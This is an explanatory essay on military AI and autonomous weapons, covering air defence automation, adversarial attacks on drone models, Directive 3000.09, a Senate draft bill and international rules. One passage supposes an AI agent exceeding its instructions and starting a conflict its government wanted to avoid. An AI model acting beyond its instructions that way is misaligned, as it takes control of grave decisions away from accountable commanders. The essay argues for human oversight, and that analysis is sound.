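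The argument is convincing where people have no time to decide. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers 6 kilometres in 20 seconds. Ships and air defence batteries have had automatic modes for decades. Jamming has a similar effect, because a pilot who has lost contact with a drone can't approve its actions. But these are narrow jobs, and machines still make mistakes in them. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three people.

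Planning is different because skipping a commander's hour-long review brings an advantage only if the enemy can exploit that hour, however slow the review looks beside faster AI. Moving troops and supplies often takes days, and a bad plan carried out quickly may be worse than a good one that starts an hour later.

AI systems are harder to make reliable in war than in business, because an enemy searches for inputs that make them fail. If thousands of drones run the same model, a trick that fools one may fool them all, whereas human pilots make more varied mistakes. Tests under ordinary conditions will therefore overstate how well a system works in battle. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would require tests against "adaptive adversaries", but the Pentagon had proposed cutting its testing office's budget by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves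 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Commanders also have their own reasons to keep control. They answer for what their forces do, and an army depends on units following orders even when they think they know better. Trump's memorandum orders faster adoption of AI but still makes commanders accountable and calls for systems that people can monitor and correct. An agent that exceeds its instructions could start a fight its government wanted to avoid. Armies therefore have a reason to prefer systems that act autonomously within a tightly defined job to agents with wide discretion.

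American policy permits autonomous weapons. The latest public version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. An official told Breaking Defense when it came out that it prohibits no particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update by 3 September, but no new text seems to have been published.

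The Senate committee's draft would go further. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system and that the system record how it selected targets, and it would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Rules outside the United States are no firmer. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that governments have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and they were due to discuss the basis for a possible international instrument in Geneva in November (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*). Frequent redesign also means that lawyers may approve one version of a weapon while soldiers use the next. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) discusses ways to fit legal reviews to technology that changes this fast.

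The definition matters even for narrow drones. The directive covers systems that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and CSIS says officials still apply this mainly to drones and munitions. CSIS wants the definition to include the software that assigns their targets. Otherwise an army could follow the rules for every drone while a program chose all the targets.
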